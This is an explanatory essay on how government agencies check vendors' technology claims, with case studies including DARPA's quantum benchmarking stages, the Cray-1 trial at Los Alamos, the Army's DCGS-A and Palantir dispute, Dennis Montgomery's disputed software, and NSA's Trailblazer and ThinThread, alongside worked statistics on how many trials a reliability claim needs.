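|---|---|---|---|
| A, six months | Whether the concept for a complete machine is plausible | $1 million | Google, Quandela |
| B, one year | The development plan, its risks and the prototypes that would reduce them | $15 million | Nord Quantique, Photonic, Quantinuum, Quantum Motion, QuEra, Silicon Quantum Computing, Xanadu |
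| C | Whether the company can build the machine as designed and make it work | $300 million | Atom Computing, Diraq, IBM, IonQ, Microsoft, PsiQuantum |

Eighteen awards at Stage A would cost at most $18 million, while six at Stage C could cost $1.8 billion. DARPA can therefore reject a weak concept before spending much on it. In the last stage, a government team tests components, subsystems and algorithms instead of relying on the company's own results.

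In April 2025, DARPA named 16 companies for Stage A of its Quantum Benchmarking Initiative, after a panel of experts had read their proposals and heard a day of presentations from each (DARPA, 2025). Eleven of them had advanced to Stage B by November (DARPA, *Stage B Selection*, 2025). DARPA reopened Stage A to newcomers in March 2026 (DARPA, *Quantum Benchmarking Initiative expands quest to separate hype from reality*, 2026). Microsoft and PsiQuantum reached Stage C through an earlier pilot program, and Atom Computing, Diraq, IBM and IonQ joined them there in October 2026.

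Five of the original 16 were missing from both later lists: Alice & Bob, Atlantic Quantum, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Oxford Ionics and Rigetti. This does not prove that they failed, because DARPA removes a company that has finished one stage and has no contract for the next. Two of the five also changed owners in 2025, when IonQ bought Oxford Ionics and Google bought Atlantic Quantum. D-Wave was on none of the lists. The initiative is looking for fault-tolerant computers, which correct their own errors as they run, and D-Wave's annealers do not work that way. D-Wave and Rigetti still each received one of the $100 million Commerce Department awards, so an award does not show that a company has passed DARPA's checks.

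DARPA thinks it more likely than not that at least one company will succeed by 2033. The program's managing director, Micah Stoutimore, says in *DARPA picks 4 more teams to prove a useful quantum computer* (Stanciuc, 2026) that his team "increasingly" expects this. Such a forecast can be right even if each company will probably fail. If six companies each had an independent 15% chance, there would be a 62% chance that at least one would succeed, but an agency that had to pick one today would have an 85% chance of being wrong. The companies' chances are unlikely to be fully independent, since all six need to find problems valuable enough to cover the cost of their machines.

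The government has its own interests when it judges vendors' claims. *Department of War Announces $350 Million in Quantum Computing Initiatives* (2026) reports that the Pentagon offered PsiQuantum a conditional loan of $150 million while DARPA was testing its design. The Commerce Department has an award with Atom Computing. DARPA faced a similar conflict of interest when it financed parallel computers, but this time it has a separate verification team and is evaluating rival designs simultaneously. It has promised to share the results with other parts of the government. Unless it also publishes the detailed evidence, outsiders will not be able to repeat its checks as Dash repeated McGeoch and Wang's.

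Passing Stage C would not show that a machine is useful for defense. The Pentagon is looking for defense uses separately, and DARPA plans to begin holding workshops on applications before January 2027.

### What vendors report about themselves

Few products receive as much scrutiny as D-Wave's annealers. Many public agencies start with a form that the vendor fills in. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied one such form, the GovAI Coalition's AI FactSheet. The coalition includes more than 600 public-sector organizations, mainly American state and local governments. Its form has 23 open questions about the system, including its training data and performance.

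The researchers collected 39 completed forms and interviewed 19 people, nine from vendors and ten from public agencies. Two of the researchers scored the forms on a three-point scale, from minimal to substantive disclosure, using criteria from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group. They settled disagreements by discussion.

Vendors were best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 forms earned the top score for this. Twenty-two forms received the lowest score for their description of training data. One vendor wrote only that it had used "tens of thousands of images". Twenty-one forms contained no performance results, though 18 of them mentioned a measure, such as accuracy or word error rate, without giving a figure.

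The figures that vendors did provide were hard to interpret. One reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", and none of the 39 used a public dataset that an outsider could try. As with an annealer, failed cases need to be counted. If a chatbot answers 60 of 100 questions and gets 54 right, its vendor can report 90% accuracy, although a user who asked all 100 would get a correct answer only 54% of the time. Another vendor claimed to cut report-writing time by 70 to 90%. That figure does not measure how many mistakes the reports contained, though the time saved may be what a buyer cares about most.

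The vendors had reasons to be vague. The coalition publishes many completed forms in a searchable registry, so some companies treated them as advertising, and several worried about legal risks or about helping competitors. The coalition's reviewers mostly checked the forms for completeness rather than accuracy. Kuehnert and colleagues still think the forms can help start a conversation. One city official described a vendor that gave honest, imperfect answers because it trusted the agency not to use the answers against it.

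The sample is small, and all the vendors chose to take part. The study also covers no defense agencies, which usually have more bargaining power and can ask for sensitive information in confidence. They may get better answers, but GAO found that the Pentagon, too, lacked access to the experts who could judge those answers. An agency with few experts can at least ask the vendor for every test case, including the failures, and for the existing method's results on the same cases.

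## Trials before purchase and tests with real users

An agency that distrusts a vendor's figures can try the system itself before committing to it. The trial is of little use unless the agency first settles the task, the pass mark, who will use the system, the conditions they will work in, and its own right to refuse the system afterwards. If the agency chooses the pass mark after seeing the results, almost any result can pass. If the vendor's engineers run the system in a laboratory, the agency learns little about what its own staff could do with it in the field. An agency that has already paid, or has promised its users a delivery date, will find it hard to act on a bad result.

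### The first Cray-1

In the mid-1970s Los Alamos needed something faster than its CDC 7600, a Control Data supercomputer. The Energy Research and Development Administration, which then funded the weapons laboratories, was wary of buying another new design. *CRAY-1 Evaluation* (Keller, 1976), the Los Alamos report, explains that converting programs for such a machine took so long that the government's usual protections had run out by the time a laboratory could test it properly. Livermore had recently helped develop another Control Data supercomputer and missed a fatal flaw in it. Nicholas Lewis of the University of Minnesota thinks the first Cray-1 might otherwise have gone there.

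In February 1976 the administration invited vendors to submit machines for evaluation against stated criteria. Control Data and Cray Research, Seymour Cray's first company, replied. The administration rejected Control Data's offer because its machine would not be ready for about 18 months. A rule of testing before buying favors whoever has a finished machine, even if a rival's later one would be better. Cray Research, which had never delivered a computer, lent Los Alamos Serial No. 1 for free for six months from April 1. *First Record of Single Event Upset on the Ground* (Normand, Wert and colleagues, 2010) reports that the laboratory could then buy, lease or return the machine.

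| Measure | Pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Speed on ordinary arithmetic | More than 2 times the CDC 7600 | About 2.5 times |
| Speed on lists of 20 numbers | At least 3 times | 3.39 times |
| Speed on lists of 100 numbers | At least 4 times | 4.50 times |
| Speed on lists of 500 numbers | At least 5 times | 5.12 times |
| Average time between failures | At least 4 hours | 7.08 hours in the best period |
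| Average repair time | At most 1 hour | 0.38 hours in the same period |
| Share of time available | At least 80% | 95% in the same period |

The machine came without a Fortran compiler, so the laboratory could not run its own programs as they were. The evaluators drew short pieces of code at random from the programs that used the most computer time, and were more likely to draw pieces that took longer to run. Programmers then rewrote each piece by hand, as efficiently as they could, for both machines. Random drawing kept anyone from picking examples that favored either machine.

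The evaluators also wanted a rule that was fair to the vendor. They chose one that gave a machine about a 10% chance of passing if it beat the speed target on only 40% of possible samples, and about a 10% chance of failing if it beat the target on 60%. The rule let them stop after six successes in a row, which they did, because every sample they tried ran more than twice as fast on the Cray-1.

The evaluators could not randomly select operations on lists of numbers, the Cray-1's specialty, because nobody had yet rewritten the laboratory's programs to use such operations. Instead, the laboratory's programmers chose five typical ones. On lists of 20 numbers, one of the five ran only 2.1 times as fast as on the 7600, but the pass mark applied to the average.

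### The memory errors

To test reliability, the laboratory ran a program that solved large sets of equations with known answers, so that errors could be detected. The program used the memory several times more heavily than normal work would. It ran for five to eight hours each working day and recorded 170 failures, 152 of them memory errors. In most cases a single binary digit had flipped from 0 to 1 or back. Cray Research's engineers could reproduce only 12 of these errors. They changed the hardware several times without affecting the failure rate. Each change took a long time to check because the machine ran for about four hours between failures.

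The machine passed the reliability test because the standard was lenient. It had to meet all three criteria in only one period of 20 consecutive working days, a concession to its newness. It reached the four-hour mark in seven of the 21 overlapping periods that Keller lists. The best of them ended on June 11, a few days before the laboratory changed the test program to use nearly all of the memory. Of the 12 periods that began on or after June 15, only one reached four hours. An agency that required an average of four hours over the whole six months would have rejected the machine.

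Keller estimated that a memory able to correct single flipped bits would have lengthened the time between failures by a factor of 5.5 to 9.4, depending on whether it also dealt with the 12 reproducible errors. Dorr (1977), in *Experience with the CRAY-1 Computer at the Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory*, writes that Cray Research offered such a memory from Serial No. 3 onward, partly because of the trial. According to *Serial Number 1 aka SN1* (2021), the company scrapped Serial No. 2 after another buyer, the atmospheric research center NCAR, insisted on protection against memory errors. NCAR received Serial No. 3 in July 1977 for $8.86 million.

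The trial showed what needed fixing, although nobody explained the errors until more than 30 years later. Normand and colleagues then compared the error rate with laboratory measurements on similar chips and concluded that neutrons from the atmosphere had probably flipped the digits. Los Alamos is high in the mountains and receives about six times as many of these neutrons as New York.

The Los Alamos evaluation of the Cray-1 left out most of what users would need. Keller warned that the speed tests covered only the hardware and that a new compiler would at first produce less efficient programs than the mature one on the CDC 7600. The laboratory had to build a link to its other computers, adapt a compiler and get security approval. Its first major production program did not run on the Cray-1 until May 1977, seven months after the trial ended. Meanwhile, Los Alamos signed a long-term lease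 and announced, according to Normand and colleagues, that the machine was five times as fast as the 7600, although the evaluation had found that speedup only for long lists of numbers.

### DCGS-A in the laboratory and in the field

The Distributed Common Ground System–Army (DCGS-A) software did well enough in a laboratory to enter production, but failed when soldiers used it a few months later. The software collects reports from drones, intercepts, informants and other sources, and helps analysts combine those about the same person, unit or event.

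The Army's test command tried a new version of DCGS-A at Fort Huachuca, Arizona, in August and September 2011. DOT&E's *DCGS-A* (2012), an assessment by the Pentagon's independent testing office, reports that analysts could carry out all their key missions, though they had to combine reports about individuals and organizations by hand. The software averaged 3.8 hours between serious failures, short of the required 160. DOT&E still judged it mature enough to enter production in preparation for an operational test, and the Pentagon approved a limited deployment in March 2012.

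The operational test took place that May and June at Fort Stewart, Georgia, where an Army brigade used the system in a realistic field layout. Barbed wire and guarded entrances separated the top-secret area from the rest of the system, whereas the laboratory had a single secured door between them. Most of the reports that analysts needed to combine were classified only Secret, but the software for combining them was in the top-secret area. Analysts therefore had to keep walking back and forth and passing data through a security checkpoint. Reboots and failures interrupted important work about every eight hours, and soldiers often had to redo what they had lost.

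DOT&E concluded that the system was not effective, not suitable and not survivable against cyberattack. DOT&E also reported that the laboratory test had missed the problem with the layout because poor training and immature procedures had distracted the testers and kept them from following a mission from beginning to end.

The Army responded by removing the top-secret part and fixing the worst security weaknesses. That November, DOT&E accepted that the reduced version, Release 1, was at least as good as the systems already in use, although it did not fully meet two key requirements. The Washington Times (2012) quoted an Army spokesman as saying that the Army had already identified many of the limitations. The spokesman compared the software to a smartphone, whose applications constantly change. The comparison is fair for software faults, but not for physical obstacles such as the barbed wire,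 which a software update could not have moved. The Pentagon later approved Release 1 for full deployment, and the Army restored the top-secret part in Release 2, as DOT&E (2014) reported.

### Benchmarks, demonstrations and operational tests

A laboratory benchmark measures how well a system performs a defined task under controlled conditions. It is the best way to compare two machines because testers can hold everything else constant, as Los Alamos did with its pieces of code. But it cannot show whether the task matters to users or whether they could use the system to do it.

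A demonstration, usually run by the vendor's staff, shows that a system can do something at least once. That is useful if the buyer doubts it can be done, but it is weak evidence of reliability. The first Cray-1 failed roughly every four hours under test. If its failures came at random, a one-hour demonstration would have had about a 78% chance of running without a fault.

An operational test includes the users and their surroundings, so it is expensive, and when it goes badly the testers may not know whether the software, the training or the layout of the camp was at fault. It also comes late, when changes cost more. An agency therefore needs the earlier tests as well, as long as nobody treats success in one kind of test as evidence of success in another. At Fort Stewart, the software could combine reports much as it had in Arizona, but the analysts could not get to it easily.

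### Soldiers who asked for Palantir

While the Army was testing DCGS-A, some of its units in Afghanistan were asking for a commercial rival from Palantir, a company that started with money from In-Q-Tel. Palantir's software linked and mapped data from many sources. The New Republic reports that the 82nd Airborne Division requested a $2.5 million Palantir system. The Army refused and instead sent more DCGS-A equipment and staff to Kandahar. In an internal memo, the division complained of an "ineffective intel system while we're in the middle of a heavy fight".

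All six special operations units that requested Palantir also said their existing systems did not meet their needs, according to *Special ops troops using flawed intel software* (2015), an Associated Press story. A Senate committee report, which GovLoop reproduced, noted that only 115 analysts in Afghanistan were using the Army's cloud-based tools after years of development. Special Operations Command and the Marine Corps bought Palantir's software, and GAO found in 2013 that their users considered it effective and easy to use.

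The Army had serious counterarguments. *Special Forces, Marines Embrace Palantir Software* (2013) reports that the Army's version of DCGS drew on more than 600 sources of information. Colonel Charles Wells, the program's manager, said Palantir organized its data too differently for the two systems to work together easily. Special Operations Command had found a way to move data between them, but the Army pointed out that it had more troops than the command and a different mission. Pentagon officials also said that DCGS had broader capabilities.

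The requests are strong evidence that DCGS-A was failing some of its users, but weaker evidence that Palantir could have replaced it, since most of the praise came from interviews rather than a test of both systems on the same work. Comparing $2.5 million for one division with the billions spent on DCGS is also misleading, because the larger sum paid for much more than analysis software.

The Army's field study of Palantir caused a dispute. In April 2012 the Army's test command issued a generally favorable report based on interviews with soldiers. It then ordered recipients to destroy the report and issued a new version in May. The Washington Times reported that the new version omitted some of the praise and a recommendation to buy Palantir's servers. An Army investigation cleared the officers involved. In written answers published in TheBlaze's *Questions submitted to the U.S. Army* (2014),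 the Army said the change was meant to ensure the report properly reflected Palantir's strengths and weaknesses. It added that the investigator had not traced the order to anyone improperly trying to advance DCGS-A.

That may be true, but the test command was part of the service developing the competing product, and outsiders had little way to check. Los Alamos had avoided this problem by bringing in a federal computer-testing center run by the Air Force, which agreed to the evaluation plan and reported its conclusions separately.

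### Palantir's lawsuit

In December 2015 the Army asked for bids to develop the second generation of DCGS-A. It wanted one contractor to design and build a new data system, and it planned to place the first order on a cost-reimbursement basis. Palantir could not offer its existing product under those terms and protested. GAO denied the protest in May 2016, so the company sued.

A 1994 law requires agencies to buy commercial products as far as practicable. Before asking for bids, an agency must research the market and use the results to determine whether a commercial product meets its needs, would meet them if modified, or would be adequate if the agency changed its requirements to a reasonable extent.

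The Army's own studies weakened its case against buying a commercial product. In July 2014 the nonprofit research organization MITRE recommended starting with commercial products and adding to them. *Palantir USG, Inc. v. United States* (Horn, 2016), the trial judge's opinion, quotes an Army paper of January 2015 that named Palantir and IBM as possible suppliers of the basic data system. Another Army analysis, in July 2015, rated a mixture of commercial and custom software the best option. That same month, however, the Army's market research report said the Army could not buy the new system as a commercial product. The report listed three features as commercially unavailable but gave no reasons.

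Judge Horn ruled for Palantir in November 2016 and barred the Army from awarding the contract until it complied with the law. The government appealed, arguing that she had demanded a fuller investigation than the law required and had failed to presume, as courts usually do, that officials acted properly. The Federal Circuit rejected both arguments in *Palantir USG, Inc. v. United States* (2018). It accepted that agencies need not document every such decision, but said the record must allow a court to review what the agency decided. The Army did not write a fuller justification until July 1, 2016, the day after Palantir sued.

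Both court decisions concern the step at which an agency lists the products it will consider. If it leaves commercial products off that list, it will never compare them with the system it plans to build. Neither court found that Palantir's product was better or ordered the Army to buy it. The Army chose Palantir in 2019 to lead its battlefield intelligence work. In MuckRock's *Army names Silicon Valley’s data mining company Palantir to lead battlefield intelligence*, Scott Amey of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, welcomed the preference for existing products but worried that agencies would lose some of the usual controls on what they pay.

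### How much acceptance is enough

The Army involved soldiers much earlier in the development of IVAS, its augmented-reality headset from Microsoft. Soldiers tried successive versions and answered surveys about them. But in April 2022 the Pentagon's inspector general reported that the Army had never set a minimum level of user acceptance, so it could not tell from the surveys whether the headset had passed. The inspector general warned that the Army might waste up to $21.88 billion on a headset that soldiers would not want to use.

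In an operational test later that year, soldiers reported headaches, eyestrain and nausea. The Army replied that the headset had met most of its criteria and said it would correct the shortcomings. Congress then refused most of the money the Army wanted for more headsets and paid for an improved version instead. The defense company Anduril took over the program from Microsoft in 2025, and that September the Army hired Anduril and a newer firm, Rivet, to build competing prototypes of a successor.

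The inspector general's figure was the full value of the agreement, but by April 2025 the Army had committed only about 6% of it. The Army saved far more money by keeping the right to stop than through the surveys, though a clear pass mark might have led it to stop the program sooner.

A useful pass mark would compare the headset with what soldiers already have. For example, the Army could require that, after a three-day exercise, at least 80% of soldiers would rather wear the headset than their existing night-vision goggles on their next patrol. Testing more soldiers would make it less likely that the headset passes by chance. If only 70% of all soldiers would prefer it, a random sample of 20 would still reach 80% about 24% of the time, but a sample of 100 would do so only about 2% of the time.

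### How many trials a reliability claim needs

Claims of high reliability need much larger samples. Suppose a system has a chance R of succeeding each time somebody uses it. The chance that it succeeds n times in a row is R^n. To claim a reliability of at least R with confidence C, the agency needs enough trials that a system no better than R would have at most a 1 − C chance of getting through them all:

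R^n ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms gives

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

Since ln(R) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality. For 95% confidence and 99% reliability, the formula gives 298.07, so the agency needs 299 trials without a failure.

| Reliability claimed | Failure-free trials needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

By this formula, the six straight successes at Los Alamos would support a claim of only about 61% reliability. That was enough because the evaluators were asking whether the Cray-1 beat the mark on most of the code. A single failure considerably raises the number of trials needed, to 473 for a claim of 99% reliability.

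The test can also reject good systems. One that is exactly 99% reliable has only a 5% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure, and even one that is 99.9% reliable would fail the test about a quarter of the time. To avoid rejecting good systems, an agency has to run more trials and allow a few failures.

The same reasoning applies to hours of operation for equipment that runs continuously. If failures come at random, DCGS-A would have had to run nonstop for about 479 hours, or 20 days, without a serious failure to show with 95% confidence that it met its 160-hour requirement. Showing that it fell short took much less time because it failed every few hours. In the *FY 2012 Annual Report* (2012), DOT&E's director called for more statistical rigor in planning tests and judging their results.

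These calculations assume that the trials are independent and that testers draw them at random from real use, but both assumptions often fail. If an agency tests a translation program on 300 messages by only 30 writers, and the program translates either all of a writer's messages well or none of them, the agency has in effect run about 30 trials. Thirty successes support a claim of about 90% reliability, rather than the 99% that 300 independent successes would support. A software update can also make earlier trials a poor guide, which is a particular problem with AI models.

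Unrealistic test conditions are a worse problem than too few trials, because running more trials does not correct them. If the Army had run DCGS-A 2,995 times in the Arizona laboratory, the analysts would have walked through the same door every time. Los Alamos could sample its real workload because the programs already existed, but an army preparing for a future war has to choose its own scenarios, and the calculated confidence applies only to situations like those.

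## How secrecy changes who can check a system

The most useful checks described so far came from outside the program office, such as from the federal testing center that reviewed the Cray-1 trial or the IBM researcher who reran D-Wave's problems. An intelligence agency buying a secret system often cannot use outside reviewers like these. A security clearance makes someone eligible to see secrets, but a compartment limits a particular secret to a named list of people, so an engineer with a top-secret clearance may never learn that the program exists.

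Agencies have good reasons for secrecy. If a government learns that an adversary can read one of its radio links, it can stop using the link the same day. Bletchley Park's work on Tunny would have lost most of its value if the German army had heard about it. Even a system's faults are worth hiding, because an adversary who knows them can tell which messages are safe. Facts that look harmless separately may also reveal a source or a method when combined.

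Secrecy reduces the number of people who can find a mistake. Suppose a system has a flaw, and each qualified person who examines it has an independent 10% chance of noticing. Thirty people would find the flaw about 96% of the time (1 − 0.9^30), but three would find it only 27% of the time. The three are also unlikely to be the best critics. Managers add people to the access list because they are needed to build, run or use the system, so the list seldom includes an expert who thinks the idea is hopeless or an engineer from a rival company.

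A compartment can also make one piece of evidence look like several. Suppose an official gives a vendor's claim a 10% chance of being true, and each agency that checks such claims endorses 90% of true ones and 30% of false ones. One endorsement raises the chance to 25%, and three independent endorsements raise it to 75%. But if all three agencies watched the same demonstration, or if two of them trusted the first, the chance is still 25%. Normally the official could ask the agencies what they had tested. If the compartment's rules forbid asking, the official can easily assume that somebody else has done the checking.

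### Hidden messages in Al Jazeera broadcasts

Dennis Montgomery founded eTreppid Technologies in Reno, Nevada, with a financial backer, Warren Trepp. In an interview for Democracy Now!'s *The Man Who Conned the Pentagon* (2009), the journalist Aram Roston described Montgomery as a self-proclaimed scientist with a two-year degree in medical technology. Montgomery had first tried to sell his video software to Hollywood, for coloring old films, and to casinos, for catching cheats.

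Much of the public evidence about Montgomery's government work comes from James Risen's book *Pay Any Price* (2014) and from the libel suit Montgomery brought over it. In *Montgomery v. Risen* (2016), Judge Contreras summarized the book's account and Montgomery's denials. By 2003, the Air Force and Special Operations Command had given eTreppid contracts for software meant to recognize objects and faces in video from Predator drones. The contracts were worth almost $10 million, according to the 2011 New York Times report *Dubious Deal, Cloaked by National Security Claim*.

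The CIA was interested in a different product, which supposedly found letters and numbers hidden in Al Jazeera's television broadcasts. Some of the strings were AF, AA or UA followed by digits, so they looked like Air France, American and United flight numbers. Others looked like map coordinates. Donald Kerr, who headed the CIA's science and technology directorate, believed the claims and persuaded the agency's director, George Tenet, to take them seriously. In December 2003 Tenet took the information to President Bush.

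The government raised its terrorism alert to orange on December 21. NBC News' *Bogus analysis led to terror alert in Dec. 2003* (2005) reported that airlines canceled almost 30 international flights, and that senior officials called the CIA's analysis the key piece of information behind the alert. Tom Ridge, then the homeland security secretary, later confirmed that there were no secret messages, but said that the analysis was not the only reason for the alert and that raising it had not been a mistake. A former senior CIA official told Risen that a White House meeting after Christmas briefly discussed shooting down airliners over the Atlantic.

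Strings like these can easily turn up by accident. Suppose a program produced one random five-character string every second from the 26 letters and ten digits. About one string in 20,000 would consist of AF, AA or UA followed by three digits, so the program would produce about four apparent flight numbers a day. There is no public evidence that Montgomery's software worked this way. But a list of plausible flights was little evidence of hidden messages unless somebody had also counted how many the software found in broadcasts known to contain no messages.

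### Who examined the software

The Pentagon's early evidence came from field tests that Montgomery ran himself. In one, the software appeared to recognize a toy bazooka he was carrying outside the company's offices. Trepp later told the FBI that employees had told him they helped fake the result. By Trepp's account, Montgomery signaled with a hidden cell phone, and an employee indoors pressed a key that put a picture of a bazooka on the officers' screen. Montgomery says that the former employees lied and that the Air Force verified the tests.

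The first known outside check came from the French government, which wanted to know why the United States was stopping flights from France. The CIA eventually told French intelligence where the warning had come from, and French officials asked a technology firm to investigate. The firm concluded that the broadcasts had too few pixels to contain hidden bar codes or numbers.

| Who checked | What they had | What happened |
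|---|---|---|
| Pentagon officials | Field tests run by Montgomery | They were convinced, but former employees later called a test fake |
| CIA officials | A demonstration at the company's offices | Senior officials vouched for the software |
| A French technology firm | The broadcasts and possibly the software | It found no room for hidden messages |
| The Air Force | A request for the software | It could not complete its check because the company supplied no copy |
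| Two federal trial courts | Orders to produce the software | Montgomery never produced it |

PBS reports that the French engineers received the software itself. If so, they had more access than the US government did. The Air Force wrote in 2016 that it had tried to validate the software, but that Blxware, Montgomery's next company, had not provided it. The CIA searched for a copy during the libel suit and could not find one.

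The CIA could have tested Montgomery's claims without exposing an intelligence source or requiring him to hand over his code. Al Jazeera's broadcasts were public, so before Christmas the agency could have asked video engineers how much information somebody could hide in the pixels, without explaining why it wanted to know. It could also have given Montgomery ten pairs of recordings, with a message planted in one recording of each pair, and asked him to pick those recordings. Somebody who was guessing would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right.

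### Why the contracts continued

Montgomery continued to work for the Pentagon after the French finding. PBS reports that the intelligence agencies kept their work separate from one another, so few officials knew where the bad information had come from. According to Risen, CIA officials were reluctant to tell their Pentagon counterparts much about Montgomery, so the Pentagon apparently did not know that the CIA had come to distrust his technology. This explanation is plausible, but it is a journalist's inference, and the internal records that could confirm it are not public.

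The Pentagon was also interested in Montgomery's software for recognizing objects, such as trucks, in drone video. The French finding about the shortage of pixels in television broadcasts did not prove that this software couldn't work, but an official who knew about the finding would have had good reason to insist on a stricter test of everything else Montgomery was selling.

The allegations about fake tests came to light through a business dispute. Montgomery and Trepp began quarreling in 2005 over money and the rights to the software. Trepp's side accused Montgomery of taking the source code and deleting the company's copies, and the FBI investigated. Montgomery then found a new backer, Edra Blixseth, and sought more government contracts for the same technologies through Blxware. The Daily Beast's *Computer Nerd Conned U.S. Military* puts the government's total payments at more than $20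 million over eight years.

Montgomery denies that he sold fraudulent technology. He says that the CIA came to him with the idea of analyzing Al Jazeera, that he was following orders from the CIA and NSA, and that the military used his work to help target drone strikes. The few official statements on record suggest otherwise. In 2013 John Brennan, who in 2003 had led the center that distributed intelligence about terrorist threats within the government, told the Senate in writing that the technology "was determined not to be a source of accurate information".

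NDTV, citing a British newspaper, reported that Montgomery had not faced criminal charges over the software or had to repay any money. At the time, he was awaiting trial on a separate charge of passing bad checks to Las Vegas casinos. The appeals court's 2017 opinion in the libel suit also mentions no charges over the software.

### The state secrets privilege

The state secrets privilege lets the US government keep evidence out of court if disclosing it would harm national security. Only the government can claim or waive the privilege. If a court accepts the claim, neither side can use the evidence. The plaintiff then loses if the plaintiff needs that evidence to prove the case or the defendant needs it for a valid defense.

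The Justice Department claimed the privilege over certain documents in the Nevada lawsuit between Montgomery and eTreppid. National Security Law Brief's *Contracted National Security Software may be a "complete fraud"* (2011) reported a suspicion that the government did so to avoid embarrassment. Montgomery argued that the secrecy showed how important his work had been. The privilege claim alone doesn't establish either conclusion, because the government could have wanted to protect the names of its officers and targets whether or not the software worked.

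In the Nevada case, secrecy did not prevent a test of the software. The court's protective order expressly allowed both sides to demand source code and technical specifications. The privilege covered material about the government's dealings with the company. Montgomery still refused to hand over the software, even after the court imposed a penalty of $2,500 a day, and he settled the case without producing it.

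Montgomery did not produce the software in his libel suit against Risen either. He first said he had given his only copy to the FBI, on drives that he said held 51.6 million files, but later swore that he did not believe it was on them. Contreras ruled for Risen in 2016, and the appeals court upheld the decision in *Dennis Montgomery v. James Risen* (Pillard, 2017). Neither court found that Montgomery had committed fraud. In a libel case of this kind, the plaintiff has to prove that the published statements were false, and Montgomery lost on appeal because he had offered virtually no evidence that the software worked.

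Montgomery argued that he could not produce the software because it was classified, but both courts doubted this. Contreras added that Montgomery would have lost even if it was classified, because he could not prove his case without the software. A vendor who uses secrecy to avoid scrutiny while selling a product may therefore be unable to defend it in court.

### Two systems for the same flood of data

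In the late 1990s, telephone and internet traffic was growing faster than NSA could analyze it. A small group inside the agency, including William Binney, Kirk Wiebe and Ed Loomis, built a prototype called ThinThread. It was supposed to sort traffic as NSA collected it, so analysts would not have to store and search everything. It was also supposed to encrypt details that identified Americans until the agency had legal authority to see them.

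NSA's leaders preferred a much larger program called Trailblazer. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Requirements for the TRAILBLAZER and THINTHREAD Systems* (2004) describes it as an integrated system, made largely from commercial technology, that NSA would acquire in stages. NSA's director signed its charter in March 2000, and it was due to begin operating in fiscal 2009. In 2002, NSA gave a group of companies led by Science Applications International Corporation a $280 million contract to develop it.

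Michael Hayden, NSA's director at the time, later defended the choice. His technical advisers admired parts of ThinThread but thought it would not scale to NSA's volume of traffic. The agency's lawyers objected that the system would process Americans' communications, which they thought illegal even if the identities were encrypted. ThinThread's supporters replied that the encryption was there to protect Americans. They also point out that after September 11, 2001, NSA began collecting Americans' communications without warrants. This does not show that the lawyers were wrong about the law in 2000, though it makes their objection look odd in hindsight.

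The audit includes some evidence about ThinThread's quality from NSA's own test team, which formally evaluated the system from March 1 to March 18, 2002, and was still discussing plans to deploy it. Popular accounts usually say that NSA had dropped the system three weeks before September 11. The testers found no technical issues that would prevent what was probably its deployment (the text is blacked out). They also wrote that a cooperative effort with the pilot site was going smoothly.

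Most of their other findings were less favorable. ThinThread had no user manual, no program plan and no clearly stated goals. There was no formal way to report a problem, so users who ran into trouble had to know somebody on the team. The team also had no process for controlling which version of the software was in use, so going back to an old version if a new one failed would have been very risky. Nobody had defined success, so the testers saw no way to determine whether the system had achieved it.

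These weaknesses are typical of a good prototype from a small team, and NSA could have corrected many of them with more staff. But the test does not settle Hayden's point about scale, because a system that works well at one site may not be able to handle a whole agency's traffic. A trial of ThinThread and Trailblazer on the same traffic would have been the best evidence, though NSA could hardly have held one in 2002, when Trailblazer was still at an early stage. Trailblazer's demonstration platform still had technical problems at the end of 2004.

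### An audit that few people could read

In September 2002, Binney, Wiebe and Loomis complained to the Pentagon's inspector general with Diane Roark, who had monitored NSA for the House intelligence committee. They alleged that Trailblazer had wasted money and that NSA had disregarded solutions to urgent national security needs. The auditors examined the complaint from April 2003 to May 2004 and issued their report that December.

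Others had examined Trailblazer before them. The House intelligence committee had ordered a study by an outside team, which reported in July 2001 that the program was poorly executed and too expensive. NSA invited the same team back that December. The team noted some changes in management and strategy, but the rest of its findings are blacked out. NSA awarded the $280 million contract the following year anyway. In September 2004, the agency's own inspector general reported excessive labor rates and improperly based cost increases under a Trailblazer support contract.

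NSA rejected two of the Pentagon audit's six recommendations and accepted the other four only in part. Its director replied that the world's most advanced codebreaking experts had assessed the situation and were confident in the agency's approach. NSA also complained that the draft contained wrong or misleading information. The auditors made some changes but stood by their evidence. Many of their interviewees had asked to remain anonymous because they feared reprisals from management.

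Audit recommendations can take effect slowly. The auditors recommended an independent assessment of Trailblazer's demonstration platform before the program's next major decision, then due in December 2004. NSA said in August that it was setting up a team. The assessment had not begun when the final report came out, and it went ahead in 2005 only because technical problems had also delayed the decision.

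The audit went to senior Pentagon officials and the leaders of six congressional committees and subcommittees, so some people with power over the program could see it. But the congressional leaders could not discuss the details in public, and most other members of Congress, outside experts and rival vendors could not read them.

The Pentagon released a redacted version of the audit in March 2016, in reply to a request made two and a half years earlier. An estimated 90% or so of the public text is blacked out, including Trailblazer's cost, the sum it had allegedly wasted and most of the auditors' conclusions. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's website still lists the original as classified, next to a link to an unclassified version. Too little of the audit is public to tell whether the auditors thought ThinThread was the better system, although ThinThread's supporters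 often cite the audit as vindication. The 2001 study does support their criticism of Trailblazer.

In 2005, Hayden told senators that Trailblazer was hundreds of millions of dollars over budget and years late. NSA ended the program in 2006, and outside estimates of its total cost usually exceed $1 billion. Its successor, Turbulence, began as a set of small, inexpensive tests. Former officials said Congress had concluded by 2007 that Turbulence was also over budget and poorly led.

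### The prosecution of Thomas Drake

Thomas Drake, a senior NSA executive, had given the auditors information about Trailblazer, and he later communicated with a reporter at the Baltimore Sun. In 2007 the FBI searched his home and those of the four people who had signed the complaint. Prosecutors charged Drake in 2010 with ten felonies, five of them under the Espionage Act, for allegedly keeping classified documents and misleading investigators. They dropped all ten charges in June 2011, days before the trial. Drake pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor for exceeding his authorized use of a government computer and received a year's probation and community service.

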